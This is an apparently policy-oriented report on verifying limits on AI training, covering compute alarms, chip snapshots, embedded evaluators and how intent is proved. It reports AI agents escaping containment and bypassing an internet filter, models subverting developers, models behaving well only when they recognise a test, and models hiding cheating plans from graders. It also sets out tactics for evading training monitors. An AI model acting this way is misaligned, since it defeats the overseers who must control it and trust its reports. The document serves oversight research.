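deVadoss (2026), in *Conformance as a Distribution*, analyses the same arithmetic in a different setting, where an auditor repeatedly decides whether to certify an AI system. The error there is to approve a bad system, and a fresh error allowance for every attempt "controls nothing across episodes". One remedy is to halve the allowance each time, so that the sum never exceeds the original limit. This gives a strong guarantee but makes it increasingly hard for a good system to pass. Another is to set one limit for the whole firm and divide it among the tests.

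The verifier could likewise divide a yearly limit of one false alarm in 1,000 equally among 365 daily tests. The alarm level would rise from 1,000 to 365,000, but a run with p = 0.01 in every window would still trigger an alarm after eight windows, or 40 minutes. Well-disguised runs would be more likely to escape, because each test would need stronger evidence to raise an alarm before the day ended.

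### Failed deliveries on the stock market

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) has used a persistence rule for years. Investors who sell shares must deliver them by a settlement date, and some fail to. The SEC's *Amendments to Regulation SHO* (2007) reports that about 1% of trades by value fail to settle on time on an average day, and that the vast majority of these clear within five days of the deadline. The SEC was concerned about "large and persistent" failures, which may deprive shareholders of benefits such as voting.

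Regulation SHO puts a stock on a public list of "threshold securities" when its undelivered shares total at least 10,000 and at least 0.5% of shares outstanding for five consecutive settlement days (Code of Federal Regulations, 2014). For a company with 100 million shares outstanding, the threshold is 500,000 undelivered shares. A stock leaves the list only after five consecutive settlement days on which undelivered shares do not exceed that threshold. GlobalCapital's *Requirements For Short Sales In Threshold Securities* gives the SEC's estimate that about 4% of equity securities would qualify.

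The next requirement applies after a longer period. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2011), a clearing agency member whose own failure to deliver a listed stock has lasted thirteen consecutive settlement days must immediately buy shares to close it out.

The clearing agency waits because most failures resolve themselves and the harm grows with time. Unlike the power-meter test, it does not need repeated readings to be sure, because it already knows how many shares are missing. Hidden training does not resolve itself in the same way, since a developer that stops after four days still has the model.

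A training verifier could copy some features of this rule. It states the level, the number of days and the conditions for leaving the list, so anyone with the figures can check the result. It also counts all sellers' failures together, which makes it hard for one seller to keep a stock off the list by delivering for a day. The current regulations on eCFR, the government's online edition, also set a faster close-out deadline, on the third settlement day after the settlement date. A member that misses this deadline faces restrictions on further short sales in that stock.

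### Anthropic's test of accelerating progress

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, applies a persistence test to the speed of AI progress, which is hard to measure. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, calls for stronger precautions once AI can replace the company's researchers or dramatically accelerate AI progress.

Under version 3.4 of the policy, in effect since 8 July 2026, the acceleration test has two parts. The company must "observe or expect double the rate of progress" in aggregate AI capabilities, and automated research must plausibly be responsible for much of the increase. Doubling means making two years' normal progress in one. If a normal year brought a ninefold gain in effective scale, which combines more compute with better algorithms, a year at double the rate would bring a gain of about 81-fold. Anthropic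 (2026) clarified in April that the test concerns capabilities, because readers could have taken the earlier wording to mean researchers' productivity.

The word "sustained" comes from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published on 24 July, and does not appear in the policy's threshold. In the card, the company concluded that it did not observe "a sustained AI-attributable 2× acceleration in the pace of our AI progress". The policy does mention a period of "at least three model generations", but this refers to the earlier period of rapid progress with which the company compares the new rate, not to how long the doubling must last.

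The two wordings could lead to different conclusions. Suppose the company's forecasts showed progress doubling over the next year, but only one recent model had improved unusually quickly. The expected doubling could be enough under the policy, but the company could reasonably answer under the system card's wording that it had not yet observed a sustained acceleration.

It makes sense to require more than one fast result, because companies release models irregularly and two strong releases close together can look like a change in the trend. But if progress really has sped up, a lot of it can happen during the wait. With Anthropic's illustrative figures, six months at the doubled rate would bring a ninefold gain, as much as a normal year. A company that waited a full year to be sure would have gained 81-fold.

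Outsiders would also find the judgement hard to check. In February, Anthropic acknowledged that confidently ruling out an earlier threshold for automated AI research required assessments "more subjective than we would like". If the rule stated a measure, baseline and duration, outsiders could dispute the result, as they can with the list of threshold securities. But the company would have less freedom to respond to evidence that the formula did not cover.

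### Ways around a persistence rule

The easiest way to evade a rule that requires consecutive days is to pause. If an alarm requires five days of training in a row, an operator can train for four days, pause for one and continue from the saved model. The operator loses a fifth of its chip time, but the count never reaches five. An exit condition like Regulation SHO's would not help, because the operator never gets onto the list. A *k*-of-*n* rule would catch this pattern but raise more false alarms.

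An operator might also reset the clock by moving the work to another site or company. deVadoss considers a similar tactic, in which a firm splits one AI system into several so that each gets a new error allowance, and recommends a single allowance for the whole firm. The regulator then has to know which sites and companies are connected, as it does when adding up the parts of a split training run.

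Staying just below the level is harder, but Rahman and Tajdari showed that it can work. In the last of their five rounds, the evader had a copy of the verifier's classifier. It trained while the copy estimated the probability of training at below 30%, and switched to other work when the estimate rose above that. The evader also ran four seconds of training across the boundary between two five-second windows, so that training took up less than half of each. These methods evaded the existing classifier up to 94% of the time, until the researchers retrained it on examples of them.

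Starting the windows at random times would make the boundary trick unreliable and add little burden. To detect an operator who stays below the level, the verifier could use a cumulative sum with a low reference value, but harmless changes would accumulate too. In the earlier example, if new cooling equipment raised a compliant site's ordinary score from 5 to 8.5, the total would pass the limit on day 21. The verifier would therefore have to recalibrate the rule whenever the site changed, again using periods known to be free of training.

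Some harmful runs are too short for a persistence rule to detect. Fine-tuning a model trained with 10^25 operations, for example, might take only 10^23 operations. The 100,000-chip cluster from the earlier examples could do this in about 42 minutes, so a five-day rule would miss it. The anytime-valid test would probably detect an undisguised run, but within an hour it detected only 44% of the runs with the better disguise.

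The natural fix is to add a second trigger that responds to a single extreme reading. But a day has 288 windows, so to keep the daily false-alarm rate at one in 2,000, the trigger could wrongly flag only about one window in 576,000. To set the threshold directly from data, the verifier would need at least that many compliant windows, which would take one site more than five years to produce. She would therefore have to combine recordings from many similar sites or rely on a model of how compliant power readings behave.

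Innocent signals that persist cause the opposite problem, because the longer they last, the more confident the verifier becomes in a false conclusion. Some of these signals may matter less when there are many chips. Kimpson and colleagues expect the rhythms produced by separate chips' power controllers to be out of step, so their combined strength grows only with the square root of the number of chips, while the signal from synchronised training grows in direct proportion to that number. With 100,000 chips, the ratio of the training signal to this interference should therefore be about 316 times what it is with one chip.

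Bulk inference does not cancel out in this way, because the operator may run it in sync across many chips. The verifier could investigate such a workload once and then exempt it, but she would need enough access to confirm what it was. The operator could also imitate the exempted workload, just as it could imitate an entry on a list of known interference.

### How much training happens before the alarm

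A delay matters because an operator can finish work during it. The example cluster performs about 3.5 × 10^24 operations a day. The table shows how much training it could do before each alarm.

| Rule and signal | Time before the alarm | Operations completed |
|---|---|---|
| Anytime-valid test, every window at p = 0.01 | 25 minutes | 6 × 10^22 |
| Anytime-valid test, slowest run with the costlier disguise | Up to 6 hours | 8.6 × 10^23 |
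| Anytime-valid test, cheaper disguise (87% caught) | Up to 24 hours | 3.5 × 10^24 |
| Five consecutive days | 5 days | 1.7 × 10^25 |
| Thirteen consecutive settlement days | At least 17 days | 5.9 × 10^25 |

Disguised training achieves less than the table suggests, because it needs 93% more compute. A day of it is equivalent to about 1.8 × 10^24 ordinary operations, which is still above the 10^24 ban threshold in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues. A five-day rule could not enforce even a limit of 10^25, which the cluster would pass on the third day.

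For a cluster of 1,000 similar chips, the same five days would allow only 1.7 × 10^23 operations. A verifier could therefore set the permitted delay in operations instead of days:

longest delay = operations tolerated before the alarm ÷ operations per second

If she tolerates 10^24 operations, she can watch the smaller cluster for about 29 days but the larger one for only seven hours. Large sites would need faster tests, which would mean accepting more false alarms or using better sensors. The operator could also gain time by understating the size of its cluster, so she would need to check how many chips it had.

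Reducing errors takes longer when the signal is weaker. Suppose the verifier lowers the limit on false alarms from one in 1,000 to one in a million. If every window multiplies the total by 5, she needs nine windows instead of five, which adds 20 minutes. If a good disguise keeps the growth to 5% per window, the wait rises from about 12 hours to about 24, and the cluster performs another 1.7 × 10^24 operations in that extra time.

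She could instead respond to weaker evidence with a cheaper step. Stopping the cluster for a day over a false alarm would cost the operator about $4.8 million in chip time, at $2 per chip-hour. Asking the operator to preserve its logs and the current version of the model would cost far less, so she could do that after a few suspicious windows and leave the test running.

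## Observable signs of unsafe training

A verifier could learn far more about a training run from logs and a saved copy of the model than from a power meter. But if the rule forbids "unsafe training", she also has to know what to look for in them. A run may be unsafe because the finished model will be dangerous. The model may also do harm during training, since developers often give it tools such as a web browser for reinforcement learning. A careless developer may not notice either danger in time.

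Outside testers used to see mainly the finished model, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late, because a misaligned model, one that pursues goals its developers did not intend, could start an unauthorised copy of itself inside the company or tamper with its successor's training before then. Apollo, which tests models for such behaviour, says the problems behind the July attack on Hugging Face arose long before a final test could have caught them.

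During a run, a regulator can use three kinds of proxy for danger. One depends on checkpoints, which are copies of the model's weights saved during training.

| Proxy | Examples | Who can observe it |
|---|---|---|
| Conduct of the run | Whether the model can reach the internet, whether anyone monitors its actions, what the grader sees | The developer, and outsiders with access to its systems |
| Results at checkpoints | Scores on tests of hacking or deception | Anyone with access to the checkpoint |
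| Incidents | Escapes from a sealed environment, break-ins, disabled monitors | The developer, and sometimes the victim |

A developer's conduct is the best guide to how much care it takes, and a regulator can check that conduct before anything goes wrong. For example, a rule could bar developers from showing a model's written reasoning to the grader that scores its attempts during reinforcement learning, and an inspector could check compliance in the training code. Without such a rule, the grader might penalize a model for writing out a plan to cheat, and the model may learn to leave the plan out of its reasoning and cheat anyway. But good conduct does not make the finished model safe, because a developer with excellent security can still train a very dangerous model.

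Checkpoint tests come closer to measuring what the model can do, but Apollo Research points out that many risks depend as much on a company's procedures and controls as on the model. A model that is good at hacking is more dangerous if nobody watches what it does. Incidents are the most direct evidence of danger, but they come late, and whether they happen depends partly on luck.

### Checking a run's content from the chips

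Shavit proposed an early scheme for checking the content of a run in 2023. It adapts "proof of learning", a method that Jia and colleagues had devised two years earlier so that developers could prove they had trained a particular model. In Shavit's version, the verifier wants to know how a model was made, and the developer may be willing to spend a lot to mislead her. The scheme has four steps:

1. At random moments, the chip's built-in software freezes its work and takes a snapshot of the weights in its memory. It computes a hash, a short fingerprint that practically no other data would produce, and stores this where the owner cannot alter it.
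2. The developer keeps the snapshots and a training transcript, which contains the data in the order the model saw it, the training settings and a series of checkpoints.
3. An inspector picks chips at random, checks their serial numbers, looks for signs of tampering and reads the hashes.
4. For each snapshot, the developer produces the transcript of the run it came from. The verifier repeats a few stretches of the training, from one checkpoint to the next, and tests whether the results match.

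The timing has to be random because a developer who knew it could load harmless weights just before each snapshot. The match in the last step only has to be approximate, since small hardware variations make otherwise identical runs diverge. To protect trade secrets, the developer would first hand over only hashes of the transcript. The verifier would do the retraining on offline machines that both sides trusted, without seeing the data herself.

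After confirming a training transcript, the verifier could run programs to check the data and the finished model against the rules. These programs could also check whether any model likely to cause a severe accident had received the required safety training. In reinforcement learning, the transcript might even include attempts at forbidden actions, but it would not show whether anyone had responded to any alerts.

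### How many chips to inspect

Suppose a forbidden run uses a share *f* of a company's chips, and each of those chips holds an incriminating snapshot. A randomly chosen chip misses the run with probability 1 − f, so *n* independently chosen chips all miss it with probability (1 − f)^n. This gives:

chance of catching the run = 1 − (1 − f)^n

To catch the run with probability *p*, the inspector needs:

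n ≥ log(1 − p) ÷ log(1 − f)

Having a 90% chance of catching the run takes 230 samples if it uses 1% of the company's chips, but only 22 if it uses 10%. The size of the company's fleet matters only because it affects this share.

Some chips in the run will not have saved a snapshot yet. Shavit assumes each chip saves one every ten days on average, so about 95% of chips will have at least one after 30 days. This lowers the effective share from 1% to 0.95% and raises the number of samples needed from 230 to 242.

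Shavit's figures are for a 90% chance of catching a training run within 30 days of its end, and assume H100 chips working at full speed.

| Size of run | Chips needed to finish in a year | Samples a year, owner of 100,000 chips | Samples a year, owner of 10 million chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.14 × 10^23 FLOP (GPT-3) | 10 | 24,300 | 2.43 million |
| 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP | 314 | 771 | 77,200 |
| 1.27 × 10^26 FLOP | 4,030 | 60 | 6,020 |

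Large runs are much easier to catch because they occupy more chips. Assuming that chips run at full speed is also cautious, because at 40% utilisation a run of 9.9 × 10^24 operations would occupy two and a half times as many chips, and an owner of 100,000 chips would face only about 310 inspections a year. A developer would gain little by using fewer chips for longer, because the inspectors would keep returning.

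The guarantee covers only runs that reach at least twice the legal limit. A snapshot from before the limit can't prove a violation, because the developer might have stopped there. The run must therefore continue far enough past the limit for inspectors to find evidence of the extra training. Shavit thinks that missing smaller violations may matter little, because performance improves slowly with extra compute.

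For a worldwide inspection scheme, Shavit assumes ten million chips, each three times as fast as an H100. Catching training runs of about 10^25 operations would then take 232,000 chip inspections a year. If one inspector can check 1,000 chips a year, the scheme would need 232 inspectors, compared with the 280 active at the International Atomic Energy Agency in 2021. Epoch AI now counts 20.2 million frontier chips. If those chips were as fast as Shavit assumes, the scheme would still need only a small agency of about 470 inspectors.

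### Parts that are still missing

Making the transcripts trustworthy may be harder than finding enough inspectors. When Shavit wrote, researchers had already found ways to fool the original proof-of-learning test, and no secure replacement existed. Shavit suggests that verifiers keep some of their tests secret, as nuclear inspectors do, because a developer must commit to a transcript before knowing how the verifier will examine it.

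Another safeguard is to have the developer register its data and settings before training starts, when it cannot yet know which weights the chips will record. This is harder to do for reinforcement learning, because the model produces much of the data during training. Shavit would also require every run to start from weights generated by a known random procedure, so that a developer could not report one long run as several short ones.

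Chips used for AI training also run other work, such as climate models, and Shavit knew of no straightforward way to decide which jobs should leave snapshots. Some chips would therefore have to be exempt, and the verifier could vouch only for the rest. The telemetry experiments of 2026 may help distinguish between jobs, although they had trouble with some that were disguised.

Some of the technology already existed by 2023 for other purposes. Nvidia had used chip software to limit cryptocurrency mining, and several large chip designers had agreed to adopt a common open-source security component. But snapshots would need the tamper-resistant paths and verified monitoring software that chip telemetry still lacks. The registry of chip owners is also incomplete. Nobody appears to have built the whole scheme, and current practice relies on the developer's own records.

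### Safety cases for training

A developer could use those records in a safety case, an argument that the run is safe. Feakins, Habli and Morgan note in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) that safety cases come from safety-critical industries. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) extended them to development, including training and fine-tuning.

OpenAI has taken up the idea of safety cases for frontier training. It says outside assessments of its safeguards "during training and internal use" will complement these safety cases, according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. This goes further than OpenAI's May 2026 *Frontier Governance Framework*, which applies the company's risk process to released models, and to internal models only in some cases, where they might circumvent oversight.

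Apollo Research will test four claims at OpenAI that could form part of such an argument:

- Training did not reward the model for subverting its developers.
- Strong tests do not bring out subversion.
- Models have not attempted subversion during internal use.
- Monitors would be able to detect the reasoning behind it.

Together they draw on all three kinds of proxy. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) recommends organising assessments around claims that an evaluator can verify or falsify. A single attempt at subversion would disprove the third claim, but proving it is much harder. An evaluator who reads 1,000 randomly chosen transcripts has a 95% chance of finding a behaviour that occurs in 0.3% of them. If she finds nothing, up to about 3,000 of a company's million transcripts could still contain it.

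A regulator could require a safety case before a run starts and again at agreed points before it continues, because the model keeps changing. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes earlier work by Apollo Research and OpenAI, which found that models can increasingly put the grader's preferences ahead of users' instructions as reinforcement learning proceeds. A favourable result from the first week may therefore no longer hold by the fourth. Brundage and colleagues want audit findings to state the conditions under which they hold and to lapse automatically when those conditions change.

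### The pauses of 2026

An early edition of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found that company policies set conditions for halting development when safeguards were insufficient. OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some of their training in the summer and autumn of 2026.

After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on models intended for release. It also kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says the company paused its higher-risk training environments (simulated settings in which models practise tasks) for several weeks.

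OpenAI's next pause followed an incident in a training run on 20 September, when an agent got past a filter on internet address lookups and sent a question to an outside chatbot (Press Trust of India, *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*, 2026). OpenAI stopped that run, then said it would pause all other training, evaluation and inference that involved tools for its most capable models until it was confident in additional safeguards. The Associated Press linked the pause to earlier incidents in which OpenAI's agents had probed US government websites.

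In both accounts, a containment failure was the trigger, although asking a chatbot a question does no obvious damage. OpenAI treated the escape as a warning about what the same agent might do with a more harmful aim. A regulator could use the same trigger without deciding how dangerous the model was.

Outsiders would find it hard to verify such a pause. A power meter might show that a building had stopped large-scale training, but not that a company had switched off its riskier environments and kept the others running. OpenAI also decides for itself when it is confident enough to resume.

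### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies with access like an employee's. These evaluators could check how a company conducts a training run, which outsiders otherwise learn about mainly from the company itself.

Anthropic announced on 15 October, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), that it had begun giving a METR team employee-level access, and METR had started there by late November. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic cannot veto their findings, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR may dispute in public.

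OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations on 16 November, and their access is narrower.

| Evaluator and company | Status in November 2026 | Subject | Limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Access started | Risks, incidents and safety practices | No customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | Review under way | Chemical and biological weapons chapter of a risk report | Needs approval to publish |
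| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Agreed: six people for four months | Whether models subvert their developers | OpenAI approves which staff it may interview |
| METR at OpenAI | Two assessments planned | OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run so far, and its monitors | Narrower than METR had proposed |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six-week pilot due to start in early December | OpenAI's own tests for deception and similar behaviour | Cannot publish results on internal-only models |
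| Goodfire at OpenAI | Agreed | The inner workings of models during training | Reports mainly to OpenAI's researchers |

METR's planned work at OpenAI is the closest thing to an inspection of a run in progress. METR will sample checkpoints, the model's attempts at tasks and the records of OpenAI's monitors, and will set its own priorities within the agreed limits. It will have to rely more on what OpenAI gives it than an inspector would under Shavit's scheme, in which the chips would prove that such records were complete.

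Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that Transluce's access is not comparable to an employee's. If Transluce finds a problem in an internal-only model, it can report the result only to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. This restriction is serious because a model still in training has usually not been released. Transluce can publicly disclose which requests for access OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions.

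Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, complained that no assessor at OpenAI can read the company's internal messages. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), she says conversations with employees help evaluators find their blind spots. OpenAI replied that no standards for this work exist yet, that assessors may ask to speak to other staff, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements because OpenAI signed them voluntarily, but concludes they fall short of what its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised.

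Even METR's access at Anthropic has a gap that matters for compute rules, because an evaluator who cannot see a model's architecture may be unable to check a compute estimate based on it. Anthropic also says it cannot publicly share compute and training information.

The companies' wish to protect such information affects what evaluators may publish. As recently as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were both seeking strict editorial control over the reports, according to people quoted in The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. Anthropic said this did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not seeking to approve the full text.

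The companies also choose their evaluators. Anthropic named Accenture as its first evaluator and will pay for its work, although the two already run a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. Transluce is not charging OpenAI for its pilot, though OpenAI will cover the computing costs and approve the staff.

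### Procedures without care

A company can follow every procedure in its safety case and still be careless. Suppose its rules require an employee to review each monitoring alert, and one person clears 400 alerts in an afternoon. The records will be complete, so an auditor who checks only the paperwork will find nothing wrong. Brundage and colleagues warn that auditing could become this kind of box-ticking exercise.

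Evaluators could test whether the procedure works by inserting known examples of bad behaviour among the real alerts and counting how many the reviewer catches. OpenAI says it recently worked with METR on a stress test of its monitors and plans another. Interviews can also reveal that nobody takes a procedure seriously, but employees may be less frank if their employer has approved them for interview.

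Evaluators face the same problem, because a large run produces more records than people can read. Three outside researchers investigated the Hugging Face attack and spent six days on site. They had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents, and one of the researchers, Ryan Greenblatt, described the agents as often wrong or overconfident. This account comes from *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) in Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI, but the article quotes the researchers directly. An evaluator could check the agents as she would check a company's monitors, by planting examples and counting how many the agents find.

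### Models that recognise tests

A model may pass a safety test because it has worked out that it is being tested. Apollo Research lists this as one of the main limits of testing finished models, and its joint work with OpenAI showed that models behave differently when they are aware of being evaluated. A model tested at a checkpoint during training could also pass for this reason.

Suppose one model in ten is dangerous, and a test catches 90% of dangerous models and passes every safe one. A model that passes then has about a 1% chance of being dangerous. But if dangerous models recognise the test 60% of the time and behave well when they do, the test catches only 36% of them, and a model that passes has a nearly 7% chance of being dangerous. Repeating the test helps little if a model that recognises it once will probably do so again.

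One remedy is to observe models outside tests. Apollo Research plans to examine OpenAI's internal use of its models for this reason. Transluce will be able to read models' raw reasoning, which may reveal that a model suspects a test. Goodfire's study of models' inner workings could provide evidence that does not depend on what a model writes. These methods should make passing results more trustworthy, though a model waiting for a rare opportunity might still show no sign of this in ordinary work.

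### Counting incidents

Reported incident counts can make a careful laboratory look worse than a careless one. Suppose agents at Laboratory A escape their environments 20 times in a year and its monitors catch 90% of the escapes, so it reports 18. At Laboratory B, agents escape 60 times, but its monitors catch only 20%, so it reports 12. A regulator who punished the laboratory with more reported escapes would punish the safer one and give both a reason to monitor less.

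ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California's lawsuit alleges 80 losses of control at OpenAI. That number is hard to interpret without knowing how much work the agents did and how thoroughly OpenAI looked for such incidents, since a company that monitored nothing could have reported none.

A regulator can partly correct for this by measuring the monitors. If evaluators staged 50 escapes at each laboratory, and the monitors caught 45 at A and 10 at B, dividing the reported incidents by these detection rates would recover the true totals:

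A: 18 ÷ 0.9 = 20

B: 12 ÷ 0.2 = 60

In practice the estimates would be rougher, because real escapes vary and the staged ones may be easier to spot. The regulator could also give companies credit for incidents they report themselves, and judge them mainly on how serious each incident was and how quickly they stopped it. A company that stops a run within minutes of an agent's first unauthorised connection has shown that its monitoring works. If a company instead learns of the connection weeks later from the victim, its monitoring has failed, even if it reports no other incident that year.

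## From an alarm to a finding of intent

A power reading, a failed checkpoint test or an incident report can give a regulator good grounds for suspicion. But if the rule depends on what the training was for, somebody still has to decide whether the operator had the forbidden purpose.

Suppose an agreement forbids undeclared training runs that use more than 10^24 operations and are meant to improve a model. An operator has declared that a hall of 20,000 chips only serves customers, but the building's power meter shows three days of training. At the speed and utilisation in the earlier examples, the chips performed about 2.1 × 10^24 operations. The operator says its engineers had upgraded the network, trained a throwaway model as a benchmark test of the new speed, and deleted the model.

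More power readings would not establish intent. Kimpson's detector flagged every window of a run that discarded all its updates, because the chips do the same work whether or not the updates are kept.

### Four responses to the same alarm

The agreement could drop intent and make any undeclared run above the limit a violation. Lawyers call this strict liability. The verifier would have to prove only that the run exceeded the limit and was not declared, and the operator's explanation would not affect the finding.

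Enforcers could presume that a training run that sets off an alarm has the forbidden purpose, and let the operator rebut this. To show that the run was only a speed test, for example, the operator might produce the engineers' work order, the training code and the data, which could be random numbers. An honest operator that kept no records would fail to rebut the presumption, while a dishonest one might succeed with forged records.

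A third possibility is to leave the burden on the verifier, who has to infer the run's purpose from the circumstances. She might find that the run used carefully filtered text, that it continued long after the engineers could have measured the speed, or that the company's next model started from the same weights.

Finally, an alarm could lead only to an inspection. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* recommends using compute thresholds this way, calling them "a filter and a trigger for further scrutiny". It also suggests that courts could treat high training compute as evidence that a developer should have foreseen a harm. That evidence would help a regulator who had to prove carelessness.

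Suppose verifiers receive 100 alarms like this one, of which 20 are real violations and 80 are honest benchmark tests. Of the 80 honest operators, 72 have convincing records, and 5 of the 20 violators can fake them. Without a presumption, verifiers can prove the purpose of 8 violators, and they wrongly conclude that one honest operator is a violator.

| Response | What the verifier must prove | Violators punished, of 20 | Honest operators punished, of 80 |
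|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | Size of the run, no declaration | 20 | 80 |
| Presumption with rebuttal | The same | 15 | 8 |
| Inference from conduct | Size of the run and its purpose | 8 | 1 |
| Inspection | That the alarm sounded | None yet | None yet |

These invented figures make strict liability look terrible, but they assume that honest operators behave the same under every rule. If operators can declare a benchmark test on a short form, most honest ones will, and few of them will be punished. Strict liability therefore suits a duty to declare much better than a ban on the training itself, because an honest operator cannot comply with a ban by filing a form.

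An inspection takes everyone's time, and the evidence may be gone when the inspector arrives. She cannot tell from an empty disk whether the operator copied the model elsewhere before deleting it.

### Spoofing and inference from conduct

American futures markets have a rule that depends entirely on intent. The U.S. Code (2024) bans "spoofing", which it defines as "bidding or offering with the intent to cancel the bid or offer before execution". Honest traders also cancel orders, for example when prices change, so the same cancellation can be lawful or criminal depending on what the trader planned when placing the order.

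Michael Coscia used software that placed large orders to move the price, filled his small orders at that artificial price, and cancelled the large ones before anyone could accept them. A jury convicted him, and the trial court sentenced him to 36 months in prison. The Seventh Circuit upheld the conviction in *United States v. Coscia* (2017). Direct evidence of a defendant's state of mind is usually difficult or impossible to obtain, so the court allows prosecutors to prove intent through circumstantial evidence. In Coscia's case, prosecutors could point to software designed to cancel the large orders whenever they risked being filled.

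Coscia also argued that the ban was too vague. The court disagreed, partly because the intent requirement limits whom prosecutors can charge. Such a requirement can therefore protect defendants as well as make convictions harder.

Software could be equally revealing in a training case. In simulations by Kimpson and colleagues, the best disguise for a building's power draw needed 93% more compute. No engineer would add that much to a speed test, so an inspector who found such a disguise in the training code would have strong evidence against the claim that the run was only a benchmark. The lack of a disguise would prove little, since many violators might not bother with one.

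But prosecutors in a spoofing case can use an exchange's record of every order, and a trading program may repeat the same trick many times. A laboratory may conduct only one suspicious run, and it keeps the records itself. Spoofing also involves a narrow intention about the trader's own next step, while a developer's purpose may concern what it will do with a model months later, which it may not have decided yet.

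### Structuring and the purpose of evasion

American banks must report cash transactions above $10,000. A 1986 law made it an offence to split a sum to avoid the report, even if the money comes from a legal source.

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Ratzlaf v. United States* (1994) concerned a gambler who owed a Reno casino $160,000. When he brought $100,000 in cash, he learned that the casino would have to report the payment, so he went from bank to bank buying cashier's cheques for less than $10,000 each. The court overturned his conviction by five votes to four because the statute punished only "willful" violations, and prosecutors had not proved he knew that splitting up transactions to avoid reporting was illegal.

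The majority thought structuring was "not inevitably nefarious". A shopkeeper might deposit $9,500 twice a week to reduce the risk of a tax audit, and someone else might make small deposits because they fear burglars or want to hide money from a former spouse. The court cited an 1862 tax on cheques of $20 or more, which a careful person could lawfully avoid by writing two $10 cheques. A developer that plans a run of 9.9 × 10^24 operations to stay below the EU threshold is in much the same position.

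Prosecutors had to drop many cases because investigators had not gathered evidence of what the defendants knew about the law, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Structuring*. Congress responded within the year by removing the word "willful" for this offence, so prosecutors now have to prove only that the defendant acted to evade the report.

This made the offence easier to prove, and its enforcement went badly. TIGTA's *Criminal Investigation Enforced Structuring Laws Primarily Against Legal Source Funds* (2017), an audit by the US Treasury's inspector general for tax, examined how the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) seized money it suspected people of structuring. Of the 278 investigations where the auditors could determine the source of the money, 91% involved legal funds. The owners included jewellers, restaurants and petrol stations. Agents mostly relied on the pattern of deposits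 and seized the money before asking for an explanation. In 54 cases the owners gave a reasonable explanation, and in most of those cases the auditors found no evidence that anyone had looked into it.

One cause was that the Justice Department encouraged "quick hits", which took less work than cases about drugs or money laundering. A training regulator who could win penalties from sensor patterns alone would also be tempted to favor easy cases.

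The IRS changed its policy in October 2014 and largely stopped pursuing money from legal sources. Reason's *New Law Stops IRS From Stealing People's Money* describes the 2019 statute that made this limit permanent. The IRS may now seize structured funds only if they came from an illegal source or the owner was hiding another crime. It must also notify the owner within 30 days, and the owner can have a hearing on whether there was probable cause.

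A law on AI could similarly ban splitting a training run "for the purpose of evading" a reporting requirement. The regulator would still have to prove intent, but an intent to avoid reporting is much easier to prove than an intent to build something dangerous. To avoid the IRS's mistakes, the law could reserve heavy penalties for developers whose run, taken as a whole, also broke another rule.

However, the deposit pattern is better evidence of intent than a similar pattern in training runs. A bank counts a $9,500 deposit exactly, but a compute total is only an estimate, and developers often have ordinary reasons to split a run.

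### Purpose and quantity in chemical weapons law

Many industrial chemicals could also serve as weapons, so the Chemical Weapons Convention defines chemical weapons by their purpose. Under the Convention, any toxic chemical is a weapon unless its owner intends it for a permitted purpose, such as industry, medicine or protection against chemical weapons. Lawyers call this the general purpose criterion. The exemption holds only "as long as the types and quantities are consistent with such purposes".

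That last condition turns part of the question about purpose into one about physical facts. In the benchmark story, the question would be whether three days of training are consistent with a speed test. If an hour would have been enough, the test needed about 2.9 × 10^22 operations, and the operator used 72 times as many. The type of training matters too, since a speed test doesn't require an expensive collection of mathematics problems. The operator would have to explain both facts, though neither proves what the engineers intended.

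The convention lists the chemicals to monitor in three schedules, but its ban is not limited to those chemicals. The annex on verification, which FAS reproduces, requires inspections of plants that make, process or use more than a set amount of a Schedule 2 chemical in a year. The amount is 10 kilograms, one tonne or ten tonnes, depending on the chemical.

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, companies generally have to declare a chemical at a tenth of the amount that makes a plant subject to inspection, according to *Thresholds*, from India's national authority for the convention (NACWC). Inspectors mainly check that the declaration is accurate and that the plant's activities comply with the convention, according to UK government guidance (2016).

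A training agreement could copy these layers. It might ban all training for a forbidden purpose, require runs of at least 10^23 operations to be declared, and start routine inspections at 10^24. A run below the declaration threshold would still be illegal if its purpose was forbidden.

The schedules are easier to maintain than compute thresholds because a chemical's toxicity is fixed, while a training run of a given size produces a better model as algorithms improve. Inspectors can also detect missing chemicals by comparing a plant's inputs with its outputs. A similar check would not reveal that an operator had copied a model and taken the copy away, because the original would still be there.

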